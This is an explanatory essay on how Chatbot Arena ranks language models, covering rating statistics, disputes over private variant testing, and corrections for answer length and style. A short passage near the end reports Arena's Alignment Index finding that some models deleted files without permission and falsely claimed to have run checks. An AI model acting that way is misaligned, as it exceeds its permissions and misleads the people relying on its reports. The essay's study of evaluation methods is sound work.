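Before weighting, a win by a 90% favourite adds 0.11 to the total, while a loss adds 2.30. $P_t$ is the chance that the site would show the pair being voted on. Dividing by $P_t$ gives more weight to votes on rare pairs, which stops the most frequent pairs from dominating the ratings.

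Earlier versions of the leaderboard used running Elo updates. The founders switched to Bradley–Terry ratings because they are better statistical estimates, and Arena adds that the fit is easy to extend with further features, such as its correction for style. Running updates suit chess because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so a vote from March is as informative as one from June. Running updates also keep moving a model's rating however many votes it has collected. With the 32-point steps described earlier, the rating would vary around its true level with a standard deviation of about 50 points. A fit to all the votes becomes more precise as votes accumulate.

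Arena prints a 95% confidence interval beside each rating. The founders compute it with a method that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe the votes exactly. The interval accounts for chance variation in which votes came in, but not for mistakes that all voters share.

### The case for asking the public

The founders mainly objected to fixed tests with answer keys, whose questions seldom resemble an open-ended conversation. Once the questions are public, they can leak into the text that developers train models on, so a high score may reflect memorization. For many complex tasks, the founders also write, a definitive correct answer is "not only challenging but sometimes unattainable". A live site gets new questions every day from people who want the answers, and it has no answer key to leak. Co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang was still making this case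 two years later in *Closing Keynote* (Chiang, 2026), which presented the leaderboard as a way for everyone to find the best model for their own uses.

The founders sorted visitors' questions by computer into 600 topics, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the total. The gap between two models depends strongly on the topic. An AI judge preferred GPT-4 to Llama-2-70b on 97% of 30 prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of 30 prompts about film recommendations. An overall rating is therefore an average over whatever visitors happen to ask. The founders expected those visitors to be mostly AI hobbyists and researchers, and warned that their questions might not match professional use.

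The founders also compared the votes with expert judgments, using models that are now long out of date. They randomly sampled 160 battles, the site's term for comparisons, in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers blind, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time. Two students agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama and 79% of those against GPT-3.5. The founders attributed most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

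Those percentages look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. Visitors preferred it to Llama in 81.2% of battles, and one of the students did so in 89.4%. Two judges who favoured it at those rates, but otherwise voted at random, would agree about 75% of the time:

$$0.812 \times 0.894 + 0.188 \times 0.106 \approx 0.75$$

The crowd and that student agreed 73% of the time. In the other three pairings of the crowd with a student, agreement exceeded the rate given by the same calculation by 5 to 12 percentage points. The calculation is rough because it treats every verdict as decisive, but it suggests that the crowd was a weak guide to which individual answers the experts would prefer. The crowd picked the same overall winner as the experts in both match-ups, which matters more for a leaderboard. Its votes also produced a smaller gap, since a win rate of 81.2% corresponds to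 about 254 Elo points and one of 89.4% to about 370.

### What a place in the ranking means

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives Arena's general text ranking for the week ending 6 September 2026. The last column below shows the share of decisive votes the leader should win against each model, given the gap between their scores.

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Leader's predicted wins |
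|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 50.4% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 51.9% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 51.9% |
| 22 | Qwen3.8 Max | 1480 ± 6 | 13,346 | 53.9% |

The leader should beat the eighth-placed model in about 52 of every 100 decisive votes. A visitor who tried both for a week would probably not notice the difference. Scores in the ranking for building web pages were much more spread out in the same week. First place stood at 1797 and tenth at 1625, which implies that the leader beats the tenth-placed model 73% of the time. The same place can therefore mean a trivial disadvantage on one leaderboard and a large one on another.

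Since November 2025, Arena has published two kinds of rank. The *raw rank* is a model's position when models are sorted by rating, with no ties. The *rank spread* is the range from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

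Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eighth place, has an interval from 1485 to 1503. Its best possible rank is first, because even the leader's interval starts at 1502 and no other model's lies entirely above 1503. Gemini could also belong below Qwen, in 22nd place, whose interval reaches 1486. Claude Opus 4.7 has the same rating as Gemini but twelve times as many votes and a narrower interval, from 1490 to 1498. Going by the rounded figures, its best possible rank is third.

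This rule is cautious because it is based on the extreme case in which one model was as unlucky as possible and all its rivals were as lucky as possible. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the margin of error on the gap between them is smaller than the sum of their margins. For the leader and Gemini it is $\sqrt{5^2 + 9^2}$, or about 10 points, which is less than the 13-point gap. So although their rank spreads overlap, the leader is probably ahead of Gemini, but only very slightly.

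### How many votes hold up first place

Confidence intervals describe how much chance in the votes could change the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method for finding a very small set of votes whose removal would change the ranking most. On Chatbot Arena, dropping 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change which model ranked first.

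Huang and colleagues picked those votes for their effect, and removing three at random would almost never matter. A few votes can reverse the order of the leading models because their ratings are nearly equal and because some votes affect a Bradley–Terry fit much more than others. When a top model loses to a very weak one, that vote lowers its rating much more than an expected win would raise it, so deleting a few upsets can lift the model past its rival.

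The finding does little to undermine the ranking as a whole, since a model that wins 75% of its battles won't fall to the middle because of three votes. It does more damage to the claim that a particular model is "number one", which companies like to advertise. It also matters for security, because a few dishonest votes might be enough to decide first place. The founders tried to catch suspicious voters by checking whether their choices departed from the usual results for the same pairs. They tested this on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. The strict setting caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user, while a looser setting caught 21 and wrongly flagged eight.

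Rankings from MT-Bench, a smaller test with carefully written questions and expert judges, were notably harder to change. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the experts explain this. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, approached the same weakness from the other side and asked how many votes it takes to establish that one model is better. The answer depends on the margin $\delta$, the distance between the true win rate and 50%. To detect the difference nine times out of ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, an evaluator needs roughly

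$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

decisive votes between the two models. A 56% win rate has a margin of 0.06 and needs about 731 votes. The 13-point gap between first and eighth place in September needs about 7,500. The two-point gap between first and second needs more than 300,000, which is over four times as many votes as the second-placed model had received against all its opponents put together.

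Those figures assume that only direct votes between the two models count. Arena's fit also uses their results against shared opponents, so it can require fewer direct votes, but halving the gap still quadruples the number required. Lee found that 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had win rates within ten percentage points of even, where a reliable answer often takes hundreds of votes or more. An inconclusive result for such a pair usually means that there were too few votes, and it is not evidence that the models are equally good.

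Lee proved that when every type of prompt is about equally informative, as is mostly the case on Arena, no scheme for distributing votes among prompts is substantially better at telling models apart than following their natural mix. A curated set like MT-Bench can reveal smaller differences because its questions vary less in how they affect the result, but it leaves out most of what people ask. Lee recommends open-ended voting for learning how models do in ordinary use, and curated questions for deciding between two similar versions.

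### Why one rating does not fit similar models

More votes cannot correct a formula that rests on a wrong assumption. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test the assumption that one rating can describe each model, and found that it fails for related models. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, for example, are a large and a small model from the same generation. Based on their records against the same other models, the large one should win 60.3% of the decisive votes between them, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 cast.

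Thurstone's law predicts this because it accounts for the correlation $r$ between a judge's two impressions, which the Bradley–Terry model omits. A higher $r$ makes the same gap in quality easier to see. Related models tend to share habits and turns of phrase. A visitor who dislikes those habits dislikes them in both answers, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. Between unrelated models, the choice is partly a matter of taste, which adds noise.

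To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier $k$ to the gap between two ratings:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The multiplier $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. In Thurstone's terms, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the impressions of two versions, if impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated.

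The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Related models tie in 43% to 44% of votes, versus 35% for unrelated ones. When a tie counts as half a win for each side, as it does on Arena, the multiplier for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.19. A newer set of 136,000 votes gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which point in the same direction but with much more uncertainty. Bakshi and colleagues also can't tell whether the effect occurs within each visitor's judgment or arises because different visitors like different families of models.

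When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the order of the models barely changed, so it matters little to someone reading the leaderboard. But the effect misleads developers who want to know whether a new version beats the old one, because the ratings make the odds between such closely related models look about 9% closer to even than they are. A developer would do better to count the direct votes between the two versions, if there are enough of them.

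### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

In April 2025, a public dispute began over how companies choose which models to submit to Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They alleged that a few large companies could test many private variants on Arena and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models led to the study.

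If a company tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score can be inflated even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company submits ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, and each copy's measured rating is off by about 10 points by chance. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 1215 on average. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the published score by about 100 points.

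LMArena replied that this simulation was unrelated to its actual data. The gain from choosing the best variant is proportional to the spread in the variants' scores, and Singh and colleagues had picked that spread. The objection is sound but limited. On average, the best of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so an average gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. Chance alone would not produce that much spread after a few thousand votes. Real differences in quality could, but then the company has found a better model, and LMArena argues that helping it do so is good.

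LMArena estimates the bias from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because after 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would look about 14 points too good. In the September 2026 ranking, 11 points would have lifted the seventh-place model level with the second, though LMArena calls the effect minimal. The bias shrinks as new votes arrive, falling from 11 points to about one once the chosen model has 27,000 new votes on top of its 3,000 test votes. It therefore matters most in the first days after a release, when most people look at the ranking.

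The two sides disagreed about several other figures.

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% once models with downloadable weights are included |
| Training on Arena data can raise performance by up to 112% | The test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, with no human votes |
| Private testing was an unstated privilege of a few companies | The policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer |
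| The site silently retired 205 models but listed only 47 | It will mark retired models clearly |

The dispute about open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download but which are not fully open source. Together that is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Neither side disputes that Google and OpenAI are heavily represented, and Singh and colleagues estimate that each received about a fifth of the data. LMArena says this is because the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them.

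That data has some value for training. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site. This is the 112% relative increase in the table. The test shows that a developer can train a model to do well on the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. As LMArena points out, no visitors voted in the test, so it can't show how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

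Retiring models can make the ratings less reliable as well as less fair. If an old model stops collecting votes before a new one arrives, the two can be compared only through a chain of other models. As the chain gets longer and visitors' questions change, the comparison depends more on the assumption that one rating per model is enough.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps at three. LMArena promised a smaller change, which was to label the winner's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to Arena's current *FAQ*, a model under a codename gets a public score only if it meets both Arena's requirements and "the company's criteria for public release". So a developer can still test many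 variants and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

The fresh votes remove luck from the winner's score, but a company that tries 27 variants and keeps the one visitors like best has still selected for what visitors like, and further votes will only confirm that they like it. Whether the model also gives better advice or makes fewer mistakes depends on how closely visitors' votes follow those qualities. LMArena assumes that they follow closely when it says that any real gain must come from "substantial model improvements".

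### Measures that do not rely on votes

In 2026 Arena began to measure some of those qualities directly. Its ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or researching a topic, appeared in June and Arena explains that it does not use pairwise votes at all. The site assigns a model at random to each session and records what happens. The first version combined five signals:

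- whether the user finally marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly the agent recovered after one of its commands failed
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist

A user can mark a task as failed without seeing a second attempt at it, so this judgment is absolute. The leaderboard makes it relative by reporting how much better a model does than a baseline, usually the average over all the models in use. An improvement shared by every agent would therefore show only in the underlying success rates. Arena revised the signals in November and added an overall index.

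When Arena introduced its factuality ranking in July, it also conceded that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is true, because checking facts is slow. A long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win the vote while containing errors. Arena sampled about 170,000 battles and used software to extract more than two million checkable claims from the answers. AI systems with web search then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the general text battles, about 87% of the claims held up.

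The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. By default, these results make up 25% of the combined ranking and human votes make up the other 75%. If the factual results counted for 100%, a model could do well by making no checkable claims, which the votes are meant to prevent.

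Arena found only a weak positive correlation between visitors' votes and factual accuracy. It describes the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's score on one does little to predict its score on the other. Visitors generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. The finding depends on the AI fact-checkers being right, although Arena adjusted their probabilities against claims it had already verified. The weak correlation fits the founders' 2024 experiment, in which visitors missed errors that graduate students caught with a search engine. Visitors can switch on a ranking that combines votes and accuracy, but the default leaderboard still used votes alone when that ranking launched.

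In October, Arena raised $200 million and published its first Alignment Index, which covers conduct that a visitor may never notice. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index checks for actions the user did not ask for, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. Arena argued in its funding announcement that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, so it drew the index from what it says were 90,000 real sessions involving 27 models.

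OpenAI's models took several of the top places. Claude Fable, the family that led the text ranking in September, came ninth. Arena's more useful finding was that some of the most advanced models deleted files without permission and others claimed to have run checks they had not run. Someone comparing two finished pieces of work could not see either failure.

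## Length and formatting: what sways the vote and how it is corrected

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But visitors to the site had voted on a different version, which Meta's small print described as an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena then added the released version to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap in quality was probably smaller than 30 places suggests, since many models had nearly equal scores.

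LMArena complained that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and thought Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Meta had given some indication of the customization in its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduced, by crediting the score to "an experimental chat version". The Verge noted that entering such a version did not explicitly break LMArena's rules.

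LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that anyone could see what visitors had voted for. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and full of emoji. LMArena said that "style and model response tone was an important factor", as quoted in Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. The site already had an optional correction for length and formatting, which dropped the experimental version from second place to fifth.

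Fifth is still far above 32nd. Perhaps the experimental version was better in ways unrelated to style, or the correction missed much of what visitors liked about its style. The battles can't show which, because the two versions differed in many ways.

### Length, confidence and factual errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tried to vary one feature at a time. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways and edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct and others contained planted mistakes, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, but the major ones were blatant. For a question about how to deal with stress, the answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

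Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowdworkers in the United States, who compared 5,280 pairs of answers. The website made them wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, starting every kind of answer at 1000.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
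|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which implies that the long answers would win 58% of the time. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, which implies that those would win 69% of the time. Cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its rating by 121 points among crowdworkers and 133 among experts. Filling the full-length answer with major errors lowered its rating by 66 points among crowdworkers and 270 among experts. Both groups preferred longer answers about equally, but the experts cared much more about accuracy.

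Wu and Aji also report that judges preferred false answers to ungrammatical ones, but the crowdworkers did so by only 10 points, which is close to indifference, and the experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical answers. The experts' ratings are rough, since each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Random clicking by some crowdworkers might explain why their ratings are close together, but it wouldn't explain why long false answers rated above short true ones.

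Rating each quality separately does little good if the judges don't check it. When Wu and Aji had the crowdworkers judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, short correct answers got an accuracy rating of 963, barely higher than the 955 for short answers with major errors.

A confident tone can also make errors harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to write authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group marked their errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

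Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, apparently because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. But the cautious tone led crowdworkers to think those answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones.

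Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't show which causes which, because people may also perceive an answer as more assertive when they already think it is good. In an earlier part of the study, they had 900 outputs scored for quality and marked for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less.

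These were absolute judgments, although the raters saw two answers at a time. Switching from votes to scores would therefore not by itself remove the bias. Raters also seem to form a general impression first and let it affect their other ratings. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question, raters marked them as less factual, even though the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question.

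### Why two answers side by side look different from one

A second answer on the screen can change which features a judge notices. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 116 students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. When separate groups each saw only one dictionary, the group shown the smaller, intact one offered more.

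Christopher Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so they price it by its cover when they see it alone. When they see it beside one with 20,000 entries, they can tell that it has fewer. The comparison helps them much less in judging the cover, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect without looking at another dictionary. In general, features that are hard to judge alone count for more when people see the options together.

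*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the same reversal with job candidates. Students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with good grades.

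Length seems to be hard to judge alone and easier to judge by comparison. Few people could say whether 180 words is the right length for an answer about stress, but beside a 90-word answer it looks thorough, or perhaps wordy. Headings and lists also stand out more beside a plain paragraph. This is an inference from Hsee's experiments, which involved dictionaries and job candidates, not chatbots. If it's right, the effect of comparison should be weaker for people who read chatbot answers all day, because they already know what a typical answer looks like. Hsee and colleagues similarly argue that a test score becomes easier to judge alone once people know the average, and easier still once they know the best and worst possible scores.

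None of this makes comparison a worse method in general. Someone buying a dictionary probably should care more about 10,000 extra entries than about a torn cover. In another experiment, by Hsee (1998), people judged dinner sets separately and favoured one with 24 intact pieces over one with the same 24, several more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. Comparison gives more weight to features that are hard to judge alone, such as the number of usable plates in a set or the number of bullet points in a response.

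Side-by-side comparison helps much less with judging facts. When two answers contradict each other, a reader can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If both give the same false date, comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The translators in Song and colleagues' experiment found more errors when they compared translations side by side, but they could also check them against the original text. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually have nothing to check the answers against.

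Voting on Arena also differs from ordinary use, where a person who asks a chatbot for a note to the drummer normally gets one note. Without a second note to compare, that person might never have thought about the difference in length that decided the vote.

### How Arena's style control works

The correction that moved Llama 4 from second place to fifth dates from August 2024. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced it as *style control*. The group wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low when many users said they were better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

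$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (\beta_A-\beta_B)+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4$$

The $\beta$s are the models' ratings, as before. The four $z$s describe how the two answers in one battle differ in length, lists, headers and bold text. Lists, headers and bold text are written in Markdown, a simple notation that chat windows display as formatting. Each $\gamma$ measures how strongly votes follow one of these differences. A computer fits all the $\beta$s and $\gamma$s to the votes together.

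The fit can separate a model's rating from the effect of length because the same models are compared many times, and model A's answer is sometimes longer than model B's and sometimes shorter. If A does better when its answer is longer, the length coefficient $\gamma_1$ goes up. Any advantage A still has when the answers are equally long goes into its rating.

For length, $z_1$ starts from the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

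$$\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

LMSYS counts length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 20-token gap gives the longer answer a length value of about 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalizes the values so it can compare the coefficients of different features.

| Correction applied | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
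| All four features | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length has by far the largest effect. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the formula, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Much of the apparent preference for bullet points is therefore a preference for longer answers. The length coefficient hardly changes when formatting is added.

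Suppose models A and B both have an ordinary Arena rating of 1200, so each wins half of their battles. A's answers are always 400 tokens long and B's are always 200, which gives a length value of 200/600, or 0.33. LMSYS doesn't define its unit, but the usual choice is one standard deviation. Suppose that this is the unit and that the standard deviation also happens to be 0.33. Then $z_1$ is 1. If the answers have the same formatting, the formula becomes

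$$0=(\beta_A-\beta_B)+0.249$$

A's corrected rating is therefore 0.249 below B's. One unit on this scale equals about 174 Elo points, so the gap is 43 points. A's longer answers had offset this gap, but the corrected ratings predict that B would win 56% of battles if both wrote answers of the same length.

A 43-point correction is large, since only 27 points separated first place from 22nd in the September 2026 text ranking. If A also used one more unit of lists, headers and bold text, it would lose only 13 more points.

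### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS recalculated the ranking for all questions and for a category of hard prompts.

| Model | Place overall | Place on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Of these six models, only the two small ones fell (GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini), and both Claude models rose. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but it stayed sixth in the overall ranking. The top model kept its position, so visitors had rewarded more than style.

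The separate corrections for length and formatting show that models can lose votes for different reasons. Claude 3 Opus rose only from 16th to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone, but to eighth when it corrected for formatting alone. Opus seems to have lost more votes because its answers looked plain than because they were short. A feature with a small coefficient can still affect a model's rank if the model's answers are unusual in that respect.

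The corrected ranking fits what users had been saying about Claude and GPT-4o-mini, but this is only weak evidence that the method is right. LMSYS set out to explain those complaints, and users' impressions of a favourite model do not measure its accuracy.

### AlpacaEval and SEAL Showdown

Adding such terms to a regression is a standard statistical technique. LMSYS cites *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a 2024 paper by Yann Dubois and colleagues, as an earlier use of it in evaluating language models. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compared a model's answers with those of a baseline model. AI judges have their own biases, including a preference for long answers. The length-controlled version used a regression to estimate what a model's win rate would have been if its answers and the baseline's had been equally long.

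It measured length differently from Arena, however. LMSYS gives the formula

$$\tanh\left(\frac{L_A-L_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences in length. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point a still longer answer makes hardly any difference.

Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, uses a third measure, the difference in tokens between the two answers (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). The table shows the value of each measure for the same pairs of answers, if $\sigma$ is 500 tokens and before any further normalization.

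| Lengths in tokens | Arena | AlpacaEval | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 and 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 3,000 |

On Arena's measure, doubling an answer's length has the same effect whether it starts at 20 tokens or at 1,000. On Scale AI's, doubling from 1,000 tokens counts 50 times as much as doubling from 20. The two measures assume different things about how readers respond to length, so they lead to somewhat different corrections for the same votes. Neither allows for the possibility that people like longer answers up to a point and then tire of them.

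SEAL Showdown also collects its votes differently, during users' ordinary conversations with a model. The website prompts users to compare the model's next answer with one from an unnamed opponent, and they can decline before seeing either. Scale AI's formula includes a term for any advantage the first model gets from being the one they were already talking to. About 89% of the users have a college education, and about 60% have taken part in three comparisons or fewer.

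In these data from September 2025, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties account for some of the rest. These raw win rates include any real advantage of the models that write longer answers. Longer answers had also won far more often on Chatbot Arena in 2024, with older models and a different public.

Scale AI corrects for length, the amount of Markdown, and loading time. Both answers appear as the models produce them, so users can see which model is slower. Users preferred answers that took longer, and Scale AI suspects that they unconsciously take a wait as a sign of careful thought.

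Without any correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first and GPT-5 Chat second. Correcting for length alone dropped Gemini to fourth, because it wrote some of the longest answers, and it was also fourth with all three corrections. GPT-5 Chat moved up to first. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI corrected only for Markdown. The version of o3 that Scale AI used often returned plain text, so it may have lost votes because of its formatting rather than its content. With all three corrections, o3 was ninth again.

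Correcting for loading time is questionable. Some of the slow models were "thinking" versions, which do extra work before they answer, and Scale AI found that thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on harder questions. If the extra work takes time and also improves the answer, a formula that attributes the improvement to loading time will lower the model's score. When Scale AI corrected only for loading time, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh. That fall could be partly a fair correction for impatient or impressionable users and partly a penalty for better answers.

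### What the correction removes and what it misses

LMSYS acknowledges that length raises the same difficulty. Its analysis is observational, meaning nobody changed the length of an answer while keeping everything else the same. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The length coefficient would then include some of the effect of correctness on votes.

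Suppose that half of the 43 points in the example above came from useful material in A's longer answers. A fair correction would then take about 22 points off A's rating. Style control takes off all 43, so B ends up ahead partly because it left out things that users needed. In the notes to the drummer, the praise in the longer version may be padding, but the offer of a phone number for bad nights is useful.

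Even Wu and Aji's experiment doesn't completely isolate length. A correct 100-word answer about stress can include more good suggestions than a 50-word one, so the judges who preferred it may have been responding to its content. A cleaner test would take one answer and add words that contribute nothing. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which would be the proper way to measure how much of the effect is bias.

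Arena's formula also uses one length coefficient for every question. People presumably like bullet points more in a packing list than in a love letter. If so, the average coefficient removes too little for the packing list and too much for the love letter.

The four features in the formula did not cover the emoji or the tone of the experimental Llama 4's answers. In April 2025, Arena extended the method to include the number of emoji and the sentiment of each answer, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) describe the extension in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and warn that it is also observational. A positive tone may go together with a good answer, so correcting for tone could again remove some of the effect of quality.

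A longer list of features still doesn't capture persuasion or flattery. A model could tell the user that putting up with the drums for so long shows remarkable patience, which adds a few words and no formatting. The compliment would probably register as positive sentiment, but so would a note that was warm because the situation called for it. Assertive wording, which made Hosking and colleagues' raters overlook errors, isn't on Arena's list or Scale AI's. A developer who wants votes and knows that length no longer helps has a reason to work on these other qualities instead.

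A more basic defense of the votes is that style is part of what people want from an answer. When LMSYS introduced the correction, it wrote that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and it has offered the corrected ranking alongside the ordinary one. In the dispute over private testing, LMArena similarly said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported.

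Some style features make a response better. Headings in a long set of instructions help a reader find the right step, and clear writing makes a chatbot more useful. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may reasonably want the ordinary ranking, which isn't corrected for style.

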